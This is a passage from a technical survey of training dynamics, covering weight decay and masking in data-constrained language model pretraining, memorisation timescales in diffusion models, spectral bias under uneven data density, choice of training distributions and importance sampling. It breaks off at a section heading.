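### Explicit regularisation and random masking

The implicit bias of SGD and its variants is not enough to prevent overfitting here, since the loss can rise after a few passes. In Nakkiran and colleagues' image classifiers, reusing the data for up to 100 passes made soft error only slightly worse but could make test loss, the usual measure for language models, much worse. This difference in measures may explain part of the contrast with language models.

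Explicit regularisation helps considerably. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes over the data. With weight decay of 0.8 to 3.2 and 8 to 16 passes, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, approaching an estimated limit of 3.43. Averaging the outputs of three 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below that limit. The three models trained on the same text and differed only in their starting weights and data order, so some of a single model's error comes from randomness in training and not from a lack of data.

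Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form, the penalty is proportional to the quantity z above. To test three formulas, they trained the model that each predicted to be best given 250 million unique tokens and the same compute. The losses are the logarithms of the perplexities they report.

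| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, which treats repeats as new data | 280 million | 12 | 3.23 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 3.17 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 3.13 |

Increasing weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the fitted repetition penalty by about 70%. It also raised the loss after a single pass, so it helped only when there was enough compute for the repetition penalty to matter more.

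Another approach is to change the training task. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Diffusion language models instead learn to fill in randomly masked tokens. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), autoregressive models overfitted after many passes over the data, while diffusion models kept improving for as long as training lasted. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports runs of up to 1,000 passes in which diffusion models eventually overfitted, sooner when the model was larger or the dataset smaller. In these runs, task performance usually began to worsen much later than the validation loss did.

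Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, compared the two types with weak and strong weight decay in models with 257 million parameters trained on 100 million unique tokens. The table gives the validation losses.

| Model | Weight decay 0.1 | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's advantage disappeared when both models had strong weight decay. The comparison is approximate because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on the quantity that the autoregressive loss measures exactly. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes diffusion models' data efficiency mainly to randomly dropping tokens, and finds that autoregressive models with dropout and weight decay can match it.

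Masking still helped a little on top of strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues added a second loss, computed on randomly masked copies of the text, to ordinary autoregressive training. This reduced the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as training on 1.3 times as much unique text, though it uses more compute per step.

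### Two training times in image diffusion models

Diffusion image models can reuse their data far more heavily than language models. During training, the program adds random noise to an image and trains a network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. Training draws new noise each time but takes the images from a fixed dataset, so the samples are only partly fresh.

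A network that minimised this training loss exactly would reproduce its training images. Suppose each image is a single number, the training set contains only 0 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. A noisy value of 0.6 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to have come from 1 as from 0, so the prediction with the lowest training loss is almost exactly 1. Generating images with these predictions would always end at 0 or 1. But if real images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best prediction is about 0.6.

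Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that networks learn a good approximation to the population's rule long before the training-set rule. They trained a network with 4 million parameters on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale face photographs from the CelebA dataset. Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 SGD steps, regardless of the number of images n. Memorisation began after about 300n steps, or about 300,000 for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

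If training stops between these two times, the network generates good new images, even if it is large enough to memorise the dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues call this implicit dynamical regularisation because it comes from the order in which the network learns things. Both times were inversely proportional to the network's width.

The number of times each image is repeated does not by itself explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this with full-batch training, in which every step is one pass through the data. Memorisation still began after a number of steps proportional to n, so each image in a larger dataset could be used more often before it started, and the delay also occurs without minibatch noise. This cannot be seen in training with 512 images per step, where 300n steps amount to about 154,000 passes whatever the size of the dataset.

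To explain the two times, they analysed a simplified network with p random, fixed features and one trained layer. As in least squares, each direction in the weights has its own learning speed, set by an eigenvalue. One group of eigenvalues is large and does not depend on n. The network learns the corresponding directions early, which lowers both the training and test losses. When p is much larger than n, the other group has eigenvalues roughly proportional to p/n. Learning their directions takes time proportional to p divided by the eigenvalue, and so to n. These directions fit the particular training images, so learning them lowers the training loss but raises the test loss. If n exceeds p, the network cannot memorise the images however long it trains.

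### Bias towards the training data before overfitting

This result suggests stopping when the test loss is lowest, but *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio et al., 2026) shows that a model can already be biased towards its training examples by then. The researchers trained the same network on two sets of 1,024 CelebA faces with no images in common. They generated images from both networks using identical noise, so any difference came from the networks. If each had learned only the features of the population, the images should have been nearly the same.

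On average across 15 trained networks, the images from different networks grew more alike at first and then started to diverge. The test loss kept falling well after that. When it reached its minimum, the images differed substantially between networks and could closely resemble training faces, but the usual test for memorisation flagged fewer than one generated image in a thousand as memorised.

A second experiment used artificial sequences of symbols, for which Garnier-Brun and colleagues could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. Let p be the correct probabilities of a symbol given the noisy input, q the network's probabilities, and y the actual symbol, written as 1 for that symbol and 0 for the others. The loss splits into

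−Σ p log q − Σ (y − p) log q

For new sequences, y equals p on average for any given noisy input, and q does not depend on which y occurred. The second sum therefore averages to zero, and the test loss depends only on how close q is to p on average. For training sequences, q has adapted to y, and the second sum can be strongly negative. The test loss can fall even while q comes to depend more on the particular training sequences.

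For example, suppose the correct symbol is A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. An untrained network gives each 0.5, for a test loss of 0.693. Suppose that after training it gives A a probability of 0.9 near training sequences that had A, and 0.6 near those that had B. If these cases occur 80% and 20% of the time, the test loss is 0.554, much closer to the best possible value of 0.500. The training loss is only 0.268. A network trained on other sequences would have the same test loss but would often give 0.6 where this one gives 0.9. Training therefore improves the network's average accuracy but also makes its predictions depend on the sample, and test loss doesn't separate these two effects.

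Lan and colleagues' bootstrap argument inferred a small generalisation gap from insensitivity to the training sample. This example shows why a falling test loss does not imply insensitivity. Detecting dependence on the sample requires comparing networks trained on different samples, or comparing their behaviour on training and new examples. In one such test, Garnier-Brun and colleagues added noise to training and new sequences and let the network remove it. At the lowest test loss, the network recovered training sequences significantly more often than new ones. At an earlier checkpoint, chosen because the generated sequences were no closer to the training data than chance would predict, the recovery rates did not differ.

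They attribute the bias to the order of learning. The artificial sequences have coarse patterns that a few examples reveal and finer ones that need more. Networks learn the coarse patterns first, in the same way from either sample. They then approximate patterns that the data only partly determines, and these approximations depend on the sample but still lower the test loss. The biased phase was wider with 5,000 training sequences than with 12,000 and negligible with 70,000. A simple formula that spreads probability around the training sequences, without any network or training, was also biased at its lowest test loss, so SGD is not necessary for the bias.

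These experiments used small images and moderate datasets, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues did not test large image generators. Their measures also detect only closeness in pixels or symbols, not similarity of meaning. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) points out that when language models are trained with randomly replaced input tokens, a lower validation loss does not show whether the replacement reduced memorisation or some other error. The improvements from masking and weight decay described above are mostly in validation loss, so they do not show how strongly the models depend on the particular texts they trained on.

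## How the density of training points decides what is learned first

The diffusion models that Garnier-Brun and colleagues studied learned coarse patterns before fine ones. Networks that fit ordinary functions similarly learn the slowly varying parts of a function long before the rapidly varying parts, a tendency called frequency bias or spectral bias. *Spectral methods* (2026) points out that the standard explanation is exact only in special cases, such as training points spread evenly over a sphere. Real training points cluster, and a network learns faster where they are dense, so the sampling density helps determine which parts of a function the network learns first.

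### Why slowly varying patterns come first

Suppose gradient descent takes a step on one training point x′, where the network's output f is too high by r(x′). If the loss is half the squared error, the step changes the weights by −η r(x′) ∇f(x′), where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The output at any other input x then changes by approximately

−η K(x, x′) r(x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

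The function K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training on one input changes the output at another. In a very wide network, K barely changes during training, so theorists treat it as fixed. The network then behaves like a least-squares model, in which SGD follows gradient descent on average. The results below describe that average path.

Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, study a wide two-layer ReLU network whose inputs lie on a circle and whose first layer alone changes during training. If u is the angle between two inputs in radians, the kernel is

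K(u) = (1 + cos u)(π − |u|) / (4π)

The kernel, which measures how strongly a training step at one input changes the output at another, is 0.5 for identical inputs, 0.125 for inputs a quarter-turn apart and 0 for opposite ones. A step that lowers the output at one point therefore lowers it at nearby points too. If the error varies slowly, neighbouring points need the same correction and their steps reinforce each other. If it varies rapidly, neighbouring points need opposite corrections, which mostly cancel.

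For evenly spread points, the kernel turns an error shaped like a sine wave into a smaller copy of the same wave. The shrinking factor is the wave's eigenvalue, and it falls roughly as 1/k², where k is the number of cycles around the circle, so a wave with nine cycles takes about nine times as long to learn as one with three. On a sphere in d dimensions, the time grows as k^d.

This order can act as implicit regularisation, because a network whose training stops early has fitted little of any rapidly varying noise. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) adds that the same order is a hindrance in scientific and engineering problems where fine detail matters.

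### The density multiplies the kernel

If the training points come from a density p, averaging the single-point step over them gives the rate at which the error changes:

dr(x)/dt = −∫ K(x, x′) p(x′) r(x′) dx′

Here t is the number of steps times the learning rate. An error pattern φ keeps its shape while it shrinks if it satisfies

∫ K(x, x′) p(x′) φ(x′) dx′ = λ φ(x)

The component of the error along each pattern φ decays as e^(−λt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The density of training points enters the equation for the error only as a factor multiplying the kernel, but it changes both the patterns and their eigenvalues.

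Basri and colleagues solve the equation for densities that are constant on each of several arcs of the circle. Repeated differentiation reduces it to

φ″(x) = −(p(x) / (πλ)) φ(x)

On an arc of constant density p, the solution is a wave of frequency √(p/(πλ)). Each eigenfunction therefore oscillates faster where the data are denser, in proportion to the square root of the density. A wave of frequency k on this arc has eigenvalue p/(πk²), so the network learns it in a time proportional to k²/p. If a wave covers the whole circle, the network learns the part on the sparsest arc last. Basri and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to learn such a wave grows at most as k²/p*, up to logarithmic factors, where p* is the lowest density.

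Their main example divides the circle into three equal arcs with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. The densities are 0.068, 0.136 and 0.273 per radian, against 0.159 for evenly spread points. The formula πk²/p gives the time in which the error falls by a factor of e, about 2.7:

| Frequency | Sparsest arc | Middle arc | Densest arc | Evenly spread points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,150 | 576 | 288 | 493 |
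| 10 | 4,610 | 2,300 | 1,150 | 1,970 |
| 20 | 18,400 | 9,210 | 4,610 | 7,900 |

Every wave takes four times as long to learn in the sparsest arc as in the densest. A wave of frequency 5 in the sparsest arc takes at least as long as a wave of frequency 10 in the densest. When Basri and colleagues trained a real two-layer network on these densities, the learning speeds in the three arcs were in the ratio 1:1.96:3.89.

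The evidence is weaker beyond the circle. For a sphere split into two halves with density ratios of 2, 3 and 4, the measured speed ratios were 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the experiment's sensitivity to sampling. They have no formula for the eigenfunctions on the sphere, so they offer the rule there as a conjecture. For a kernel of depth ten on the circle, the local frequencies matched those of the two-layer kernel. Deeper networks differed mainly at low frequencies, learning frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

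Two papers give the data an even larger role. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) concludes that very deep networks favour the principal modes of the dataset, the patterns that account for most of its variation, and that a preference for low frequencies is a special case. *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (2026) studies networks that map one function to another, such as the force on a system to its response. In these networks, the kernel makes rapidly varying directions slow to learn only to the extent that the training inputs fail to excite them. These results suggest that changing the training inputs can change the order of learning. The architecture still matters, since the kernel on the circle favours slow waves even when the points are evenly spaced.

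### Early stopping with uneven data

Early stopping works best if the network learns the signal everywhere before it fits much noise anywhere, which is harder when the data are uneven. Suppose the signal has frequency 5, the noise has frequency 20, and training stops once the network has learned 95% of the signal in the sparsest arc. By the formula above, training stops at a time of about 3,450, when the network has fitted 17% of the noise in the sparsest arc, 31% in the middle one and 53% in the densest. With evenly spread points, training could stop at about 1,480, with 17% of the noise fitted everywhere.

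Basri and colleagues show the same effect in a network trained on data that was dense in one half of the input range and sparse in the other. The network took 40 epochs to fit the slowly varying part of the target in the sparse half. By then it had fitted most of the rapidly varying part in the dense half, so no single stopping time suited both halves.

This calculation treats noise as a fixed, rapidly varying function of the input, but independent label errors average out more in dense regions, which have more points. Their squared size at each frequency is inversely proportional to the density, so it is a quarter as large in the densest arc as in the sparsest. In the example, the densest arc still ends with about 2.4 times as much fitted noise energy at frequency 20 as the sparsest. For noise slow enough that the network fits it fully everywhere, the sparsest arc ends with four times as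 much as the densest. Uneven data therefore hurt early stopping mainly when the noise varies quickly.

### Changing the order through the loss

Yu, Yang and Townsend (2022), in *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data*, change the loss rather than the training points. They first give each of the n points a weight of about 1/(n p(x)), a form of importance weighting. The weighted sum of squared errors then approximates an integral over the circle or sphere that does not involve the density p. As a result, p cancels from the eigenvalue equation, and the eigenfunctions are ordinary waves again.

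An experiment tested this with 1,140 unevenly spaced points on a circle and a target made of nine sine waves, with frequencies from 1 to 9. The network learned the frequencies in a more clearly separated order under the weighted loss than under the ordinary one, and the time to learn each wave grew roughly as the square of its frequency.

The weighted loss evens out learning by slowing down the dense regions rather than speeding up the sparse ones, at least at the learning rates for which Yu and colleagues prove convergence. Their limit on the learning rate is 1/2 for the ordinary loss and about p*/2 for the weighted one, because it shrinks as the largest weight grows. At these limits, every region learns under the weighted loss as fast as the sparsest region does under the ordinary loss.

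Yu and colleagues also control the order in which frequencies are learned. They split the error into waves and multiply the squared error at frequency k by (1 + k)^(2s), for a chosen number s. The total weighted error is the square of a Sobolev norm, a measure of size that can count rapid variation more or less heavily. On a circle, the learning speed becomes roughly proportional to (1 + k)^(2s)/k². A wave of frequency 9 takes about 56 times as long to learn as one of frequency 3 when s = −1, nine times as long when s = 0, 1.4 times as long when s = 1, and less than a quarter as long when s = 2.

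In their experiment on the circle, the order of learning had completely reversed once s exceeded 2. On a sphere with 2,500 points, s = 2.5 reversed it. They also trained networks to remove noise from images of handwritten digits. A negative s generally worked better when the noise varied rapidly, and a positive s helped when it varied slowly. The best order of learning thus depends on whether the signal or the noise varies more slowly.

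The theory requires that the target have no frequencies above some limit and that a weighted sum over the training points approximate integrals well. If the points are too sparse to show how the target varies between them, no choice of s can recover that information.

### The best density for a given test distribution

The results so far describe how a model changes during training. If training continues until the model fits its data, the number of samples has much the same effect as training time. The model learns the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues from few samples but needs many to learn the others.

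Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derive a formula for the average test error of kernel regression, the method to which a very wide network reduces. It allows the N training points and the test points to come from different densities. Let λᵢ and φᵢ be the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions for the training density, aᵢ the amount of φᵢ in the target, and σ² the variance of the label noise. The model leaves unlearned, on average, the amount

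rᵢ = κ aᵢ / (Nλᵢ + κ)

of each eigenfunction. The number κ depends on the eigenvalues, on N and on any explicit penalty, and it acts as a threshold, because the model has learned φᵢ once Nλᵢ is much larger than κ. Rearranged, the test error is

E = Σᵢⱼ rᵢ Oᵢⱼ rⱼ + (γ′ / (1 − γ)) · (Σᵢ rᵢ² + σ²)

The overlap Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢφⱼ over the test density. When the training and test densities match, it equals 1 for i = j and 0 otherwise. The factor γ is N times the sum of λᵢ²/(Nλᵢ + κ)², and γ′ is the same sum with each term multiplied by Oᵢᵢ. The first part of E is the error of the average model, weighted by the test density. The rest comes from the randomness of the training sample, including its label noise. The test density affects E only through the overlaps, whereas the training density affects what the model learns.

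A linear case from the same work shows why matching the densities need not be best. The target depends on 60 input directions, but the first 40 account for 99.5% of its squared weights. The test inputs vary equally in all 120 available directions, while the training inputs vary equally in the first M and not at all in the rest. The labels have no noise. Without an explicit penalty, the formula leaves a fraction 1 − N/M of the error on the weights in the first M directions until N reaches M, and all of the error on the others. The table gives the test error as a percentage of the error of a model that always predicts zero.

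| Training inputs vary in | 20 samples | 40 samples | 60 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first 40 directions | 50.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| The first 60 directions | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |
| All 120 directions, as in the test | 83.3% | 66.7% | 50% |

With 40 samples, ignoring the 20 minor directions works much better than spreading the samples over them. With 60 samples, ignoring them leaves an error that more data won't remove, as with the endless diagonal stream in the first section. The matched density does worst at all three sample sizes because it uses samples on 60 directions that don't affect the output.

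Canatar and colleagues also optimised the training density for telling apart real images of the digits 8 and 9 from MNIST, with every test image equally likely. Because the formula for E is differentiable, they could adjust each image's selection probability by gradient descent. With 30 training samples, the optimised density gave a lower test error than uniform sampling. It favoured images near the centre of their class, which look like typical 8s and 9s. With more samples, the best density was flatter, and a density that was best for a few samples could be worse than the alternatives. A plausible reason is that a model can learn little more from a few samples than what a typical digit looks like, and the remaining errors are then on unusual digits, which this density rarely selects.

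Experiments with three-layer networks of width 2,000 matched the predicted errors. The method is limited as a way to choose data, however, because it needs the exact test distribution and the correct label of every candidate image. Anyone with all those labels could simply train on them. The result shows how much the density matters, but the method would reduce labelling only if a density optimised on one dataset also worked on others.

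### Samples that are worth more than test samples

If the best training density differs from the test density, training samples from another distribution can be more useful than samples from the test distribution. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, calculate how much more useful they can be in high-dimensional regression. Their setting resembles that of Lin and colleagues. Test inputs have variance i^(−a) in the i-th direction, and that direction contributes i^(−b) to the output.

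Now let the training inputs have variance i^(−(a−δ)) for some positive δ, so that they vary more in the later directions. The error in the i-th weight is proportional to 1/N divided by the training variance, and the test error multiplies it by the test variance. Learning the i-th direction therefore costs i^(−δ)/N instead of 1/N. If δ is below 1, learning k directions costs about k^(1−δ)/N, while the unlearned directions add k^(1−b). The two balance when k = N^(1/(b−δ)), and the error is then governed by

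N^(−(b−1)/(b−δ))

For b = 2, δ = 0.5 and a million samples, this is 0.0001, compared with 0.001 for samples from the test distribution, ignoring constants. The model can learn about 10,000 directions instead of 1,000. Some of the gain comes from the training inputs being larger, but scaling them down to the same total variance would change the error only by a constant factor. Wu and colleagues call this effect positive distribution shift. When δ is negative, the effect reverses, and many more samples from the shifted distribution are needed before they improve the rate at all.

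They also ask when a mixture of two datasets beats both of its parts. In their theory, the rate improves only if δ is above 1 and the shifted dataset grows more slowly than the target dataset, though not too slowly. They looked for a similar pattern in a language model with 81.5 million parameters. The target text came from StackExchange, a set of question-and-answer sites, and the auxiliary text came from six other sources where words rare on StackExchange are more common. When the number of auxiliary tokens grew as the 1.25th power of the number of target tokens, the test loss fell faster with the mixture than with either dataset alone. At powers of 0.75 and 1.75, it did not fall noticeably faster. This agrees with the theory that relative growth matters, but the theory predicts an improvement only at powers below 1. The target data grew only from 4 to 20 million tokens, which is a short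 range for measuring a rate.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows that matching the training distribution to the test distribution is not always best, even when the learner is the best efficient algorithm for each training distribution. These gains therefore need not come from compensating for a weak learner. The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptography rests on the same unproved assumption.

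The construction uses functions of n bits that look random to anyone without a secret key. On n special inputs, the correct labels together give the key. If the test inputs are uniform and n is 100, a random input is special with probability about 10⁻²⁸, so a learner trained on the test distribution will practically never see one. A learner trained only on the special inputs sees all 100 within several hundred draws, recovers the key and can then compute the function on every input. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that this relies on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether natural problems have the same property. The limit on computing time is also essential, because without it a polynomial number of samples from the test distribution is enough.

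Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, search for a training density that works well on average over a family of test distributions. For a standard five-dimensional test function, kernel regression on 16,384 samples had a relative error of 0.754 with a standard normal density and 0.144 with the optimised one. But the search needed many evaluations of the function, and the gains were smaller after Guerra and colleagues counted those evaluations.

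The search is harder for neural networks, so the method minimises an upper bound instead. The bound adds the error on the training density to a penalty for its distance from the test distributions, and it holds only if there is a limit on how steeply the network and the true function can change. In two physics problems where networks learned to replace a differential-equation solver, the error fell over several rounds of training and adjusting the density. *Mixed-Sample SGD* (2025) chooses the mix of samples during training. It alternates between a source and a target dataset, adjusting the rate according to which is more useful.

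### What a fixed kernel leaves out

The kernel theory assumes a network so wide that its kernel doesn't change during training. The theorem of Basri and colleagues for deep networks requires a width of at least the 24th power of the number of training points, which is 10⁴⁸ neurons for 100 points. Their predictions hold in far smaller networks, so the requirement probably comes from the proof technique. More seriously, the theory leaves out feature learning, in which the kernel changes as neurons turn towards the directions that matter.

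The density of the inputs can affect feature learning much more than it affects a fixed kernel. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) return to targets that depend on one unknown direction θ in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*. For the target z³ − 3z, one-pass SGD started slowly because the label had no linear correlation with the projection z. They shift the mean of the inputs by a random vector with standard normal coordinates, which moves the mean of z by μ, typically around 1. The correlation between the label and z is then 3μ², so the gradient pulls the neuron strongly towards θ from the start. They describe the shift as small, but it is as large as the natural spread of each coordinate.

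Their algorithm uses shifted inputs until the neuron has some overlap with θ, then switches to ordinary inputs. If the learner knows the function g, it needs about d(log d)² examples for any target that meets their smoothness conditions. For d = 10,000 that is roughly 850,000 examples, compared with about 10⁸ for plain one-pass SGD on z³ − 3z. The algorithm succeeds with probability close to one half, the best possible because half of all random starts point away from θ.

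When g is unknown and a two-layer ReLU network must also learn it, the guarantee requires more examples, about d² log d. This improves on plain SGD for harder targets such as z⁴ − 6z² + 3, where plain SGD needs about d³, but not for z³ − 3z.

A similar shift works for functions of a few inputs that are each 1 or −1. The product of three such inputs has no correlation with any one of them if they are balanced, but if each has mean 0.5, its covariance with each is about 0.19. Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, with randomly biased inputs, SGD on a two-layer network of finite width can learn any function of a few such inputs from about d² examples. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that using each example twice did not help with a similar product, so changing the density can help in cases where reusing samples does not.

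Some evidence from larger networks suggests that the exact shape of the density matters less than the range it covers. *MambaSplit* (2026) trains a network to separate two overlapping structures in microscope images, drawing the mixing ratio of each training image from a chosen distribution. Three distributions that covered the full range of ratios gave results within about 0.7 decibels of each other, even though one concentrated on balanced mixtures and another added extra images at exactly equal shares. Training only on equal shares gave substantially worse results.

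## Sampling some points more often and correcting with weights

Changing the density of the training points changes the loss as well as the order of learning. Importance sampling changes only the draws. It takes points from a density q instead of the density of interest p, and multiplies each point's gradient by the importance weight p/q. The expected gradient stays the same because q cancels:

∫ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · ∇ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p(x) ∇ℓ(x) dx

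This holds for any q that is positive wherever p is. In a fixed dataset of N examples, p is 1/N, so an example that SGD draws with probability qᵢ gets the weight 1/(Nqᵢ).

### The same loss with different noise

Although the average gradient stays the same, the spread around it does not. The weighted gradients have a mean squared length of

∫ (p(x)²/q(x)) ‖∇ℓ(x)‖² dx

Subtracting the squared length of the average gradient gives tr Σ, the noise for one example per step.

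Suppose 90% of the inputs come from a common region where every gradient has length 1, and 10% from a rare region where every gradient has length 9. Under plain sampling the mean squared length is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 81 = 9.0. If SGD draws from both regions equally often, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Every weighted gradient then has length 1.8, and the mean squared length is 3.24. How much of this is noise depends on the directions of the gradients:

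| Gradients in the two regions | Noise, plain sampling | Noise, equal draws with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 5.76 | 0 |
| At right angles | 7.38 | 1.62 |
| Opposite directions | 9.00 | 3.24 |

If the gradients point the same way, every draw gives exactly the full gradient and the noise disappears.

The hidden penalty on gradient variability is proportional to tr Σ, so it shrinks as well. It also weights regions differently, because squared gradients now count in proportion to p²/q instead of p. In the example, this factor rises from 0.9 to 1.62 in the common region and falls from 0.1 to 0.02 in the rare one. Oversampling a region therefore weakens the penalty on large gradients there. It also weakens the bootstrap argument of Lan and colleagues, because reweighted draws from a different density no longer resemble drawing a new training set.

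### The density with the least noise

The average gradient does not depend on q, so the density with the least noise is the one that minimises the mean squared length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(∫ p‖∇ℓ‖ dx)² = (∫ (p‖∇ℓ‖/√q) · √q dx)² ≤ ∫ (p²/q) ‖∇ℓ‖² dx

because q integrates to 1. The two sides are equal only if q is proportional to p‖∇ℓ‖, which makes all the weighted gradients equally long. In the example, p‖∇ℓ‖ is 0.9 in both regions, so equal draws are already optimal. Using this density exactly would require every example's gradient at the current weights, which costs as much as the full-batch step that SGD is meant to avoid.

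Fixed densities are cheaper. Needell, Srebro and Ward (2013), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm*, analyse them for convex losses with a single minimum. Let Lᵢ be the greatest curvature of example i's loss, μ the least curvature of the average loss, and σ² the average squared gradient at the minimum. With uniform draws, SGD reaches a squared distance of ε from the minimum in a number of steps proportional to

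L_max/μ + σ²/(μ²ε)

apart from a logarithmic factor. Drawing examples in proportion to Lᵢ replaces the largest curvature, L_max, by the average. However, SGD then rarely draws examples with low curvature and gives them large weights when it does, which can increase the σ² term. Needell and colleagues avoid this by making half of the draws uniform. No weight then exceeds 2, and both terms stay within a factor of two of their better values.

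They illustrate the gain with one steep example that alone determines the first weight and N gentle examples that determine the second. For N = 1,000, the steep example is drawn on average about once in 1,001 draws with uniform sampling, once in two with sampling in proportion to curvature, and about once in four with the half-uniform mixture.

The weights have to match the sampling probabilities. The Kaczmarz method for linear equations divides each step by the squared length of the equation's coefficient vector, which is the right correction if it samples equations in proportion to that squared length. Needell and colleagues show that with uniform sampling, the method solves a reweighted least-squares problem instead of the original one.

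### What the sampler does to test error

These guarantees concern how fast training reaches a single minimum. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026) instead measured test accuracy in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*. They trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10 with samplers that all keep the expected gradient unchanged. One sampler draws images in proportion to their gradient norm. For another, they first trained three small networks briefly and ranked the images by loss in each. This sampler favours images whose rank varies most between the networks. Mislabelled images tend to rank among the hardest in all three, so it mostly avoids them.

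The table gives the final test accuracy in percent. Horváth and colleagues corrupted the labels either at random or on the images with the largest gradients.

| Wrong training labels | Plain sampling | By gradient norm | By rank variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.70 | 90.81 | 92.47 |
| 10%, random | 87.78 | 89.30 | 90.36 |
| 25%, random | 77.69 | 85.98 | 87.00 |
| 10%, largest gradients | 86.59 | 10.00 | 89.28 |
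| 25%, largest gradients | 74.91 | 10.00 | 84.52 |

Gradient-norm sampling reduced accuracy on clean data by 2.9 points. The sampling density minimises gradient noise only if the norms are up to date, so this result doesn't prove that less noise is worse. When the images with the largest gradients had wrong labels, the sampler drew them up to 83% of the time and the network ended at chance accuracy.

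Rank-variance sampling shows that a sampler can change the result of training without changing the expected gradient. In the last row, it reduced the share of wrong labels that the network fitted from 94% to 15%. Early in training, its steps had about 2.8 times the mean squared length of plain sampling's, so lower noise does not explain the reduction. How often a sampler draws mislabelled images seems to matter more. Two samplers that drew them about 72% as often as plain sampling reached accuracies of 76.1% and 76.0%.

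Horváth and colleagues call the gain a finite-horizon effect. A typical mislabelled image is sampled about 11 times less often, with a weight 11 times larger, and they hypothesise that the clean images undo each of these rare, large updates before the network starts memorising. If they are right, the gain could disappear with much longer training.

Another way of reducing the noise had a better effect on test error. *Stochastic Gradient Optimization with Model-Assisted Sampling* (Pohjankukka and Heikkonen, 2026) uses a model to predict every example's gradient, averages the predictions, and adds a weighted correction from the examples in the minibatch. The correction keeps the estimate unbiased however poor the predictions are, and predicting zero for every example gives ordinary SGD. Performance improved in 71% to 86% of the experiments. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, the method generalised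 clearly better in about half the epochs. Part of this gain could come from faster optimisation, so it's unclear whether the less noisy gradients led to a better solution.

### Why weights fade in classification

Importance weights can also stop mattering if training continues long enough. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that a linear classifier can label every training example correctly. Let m be an example's score for its correct label, which is positive when the classifier is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), never reaches zero, so scaling up a correct classifier always lowers it. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

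When an example's score m is large, its loss is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest scores dominate the gradient. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent therefore converges in direction to the largest-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training examples. *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) proves that SGD with momentum and a small enough constant learning rate has the same limit, whether it samples with or without replacement.

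Weighting an example by c changes its loss from e^(−m) to c · e^(−m), which equals e^(−(m − ln c)). A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering the score m by about 5.5, which is a large change when scores are around 5 but negligible when they are in the hundreds. Drawing an example 256 times as often has the same average effect, so the limit depends on neither the weights nor the sampling frequency.

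The weight fades slowly, as a case with an exact solution shows. Place a positive example at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1, and predict the sign of ax + b. Use the loss e^(−m), give the positive example a weight of 256, and start from a = b = 0. After time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), gradient flow gives the two examples scores of ln(1 + 512t) and ln(1 + 2t). The boundary is then here:

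| Time t | Boundary with weight 256 | Boundary without weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 | 0 |
| 100 | −0.34 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 | 0 |

The weighted boundary starts close to the negative example and creeps towards the midpoint, which has the largest margin.

### How long the effect lasts in deep networks

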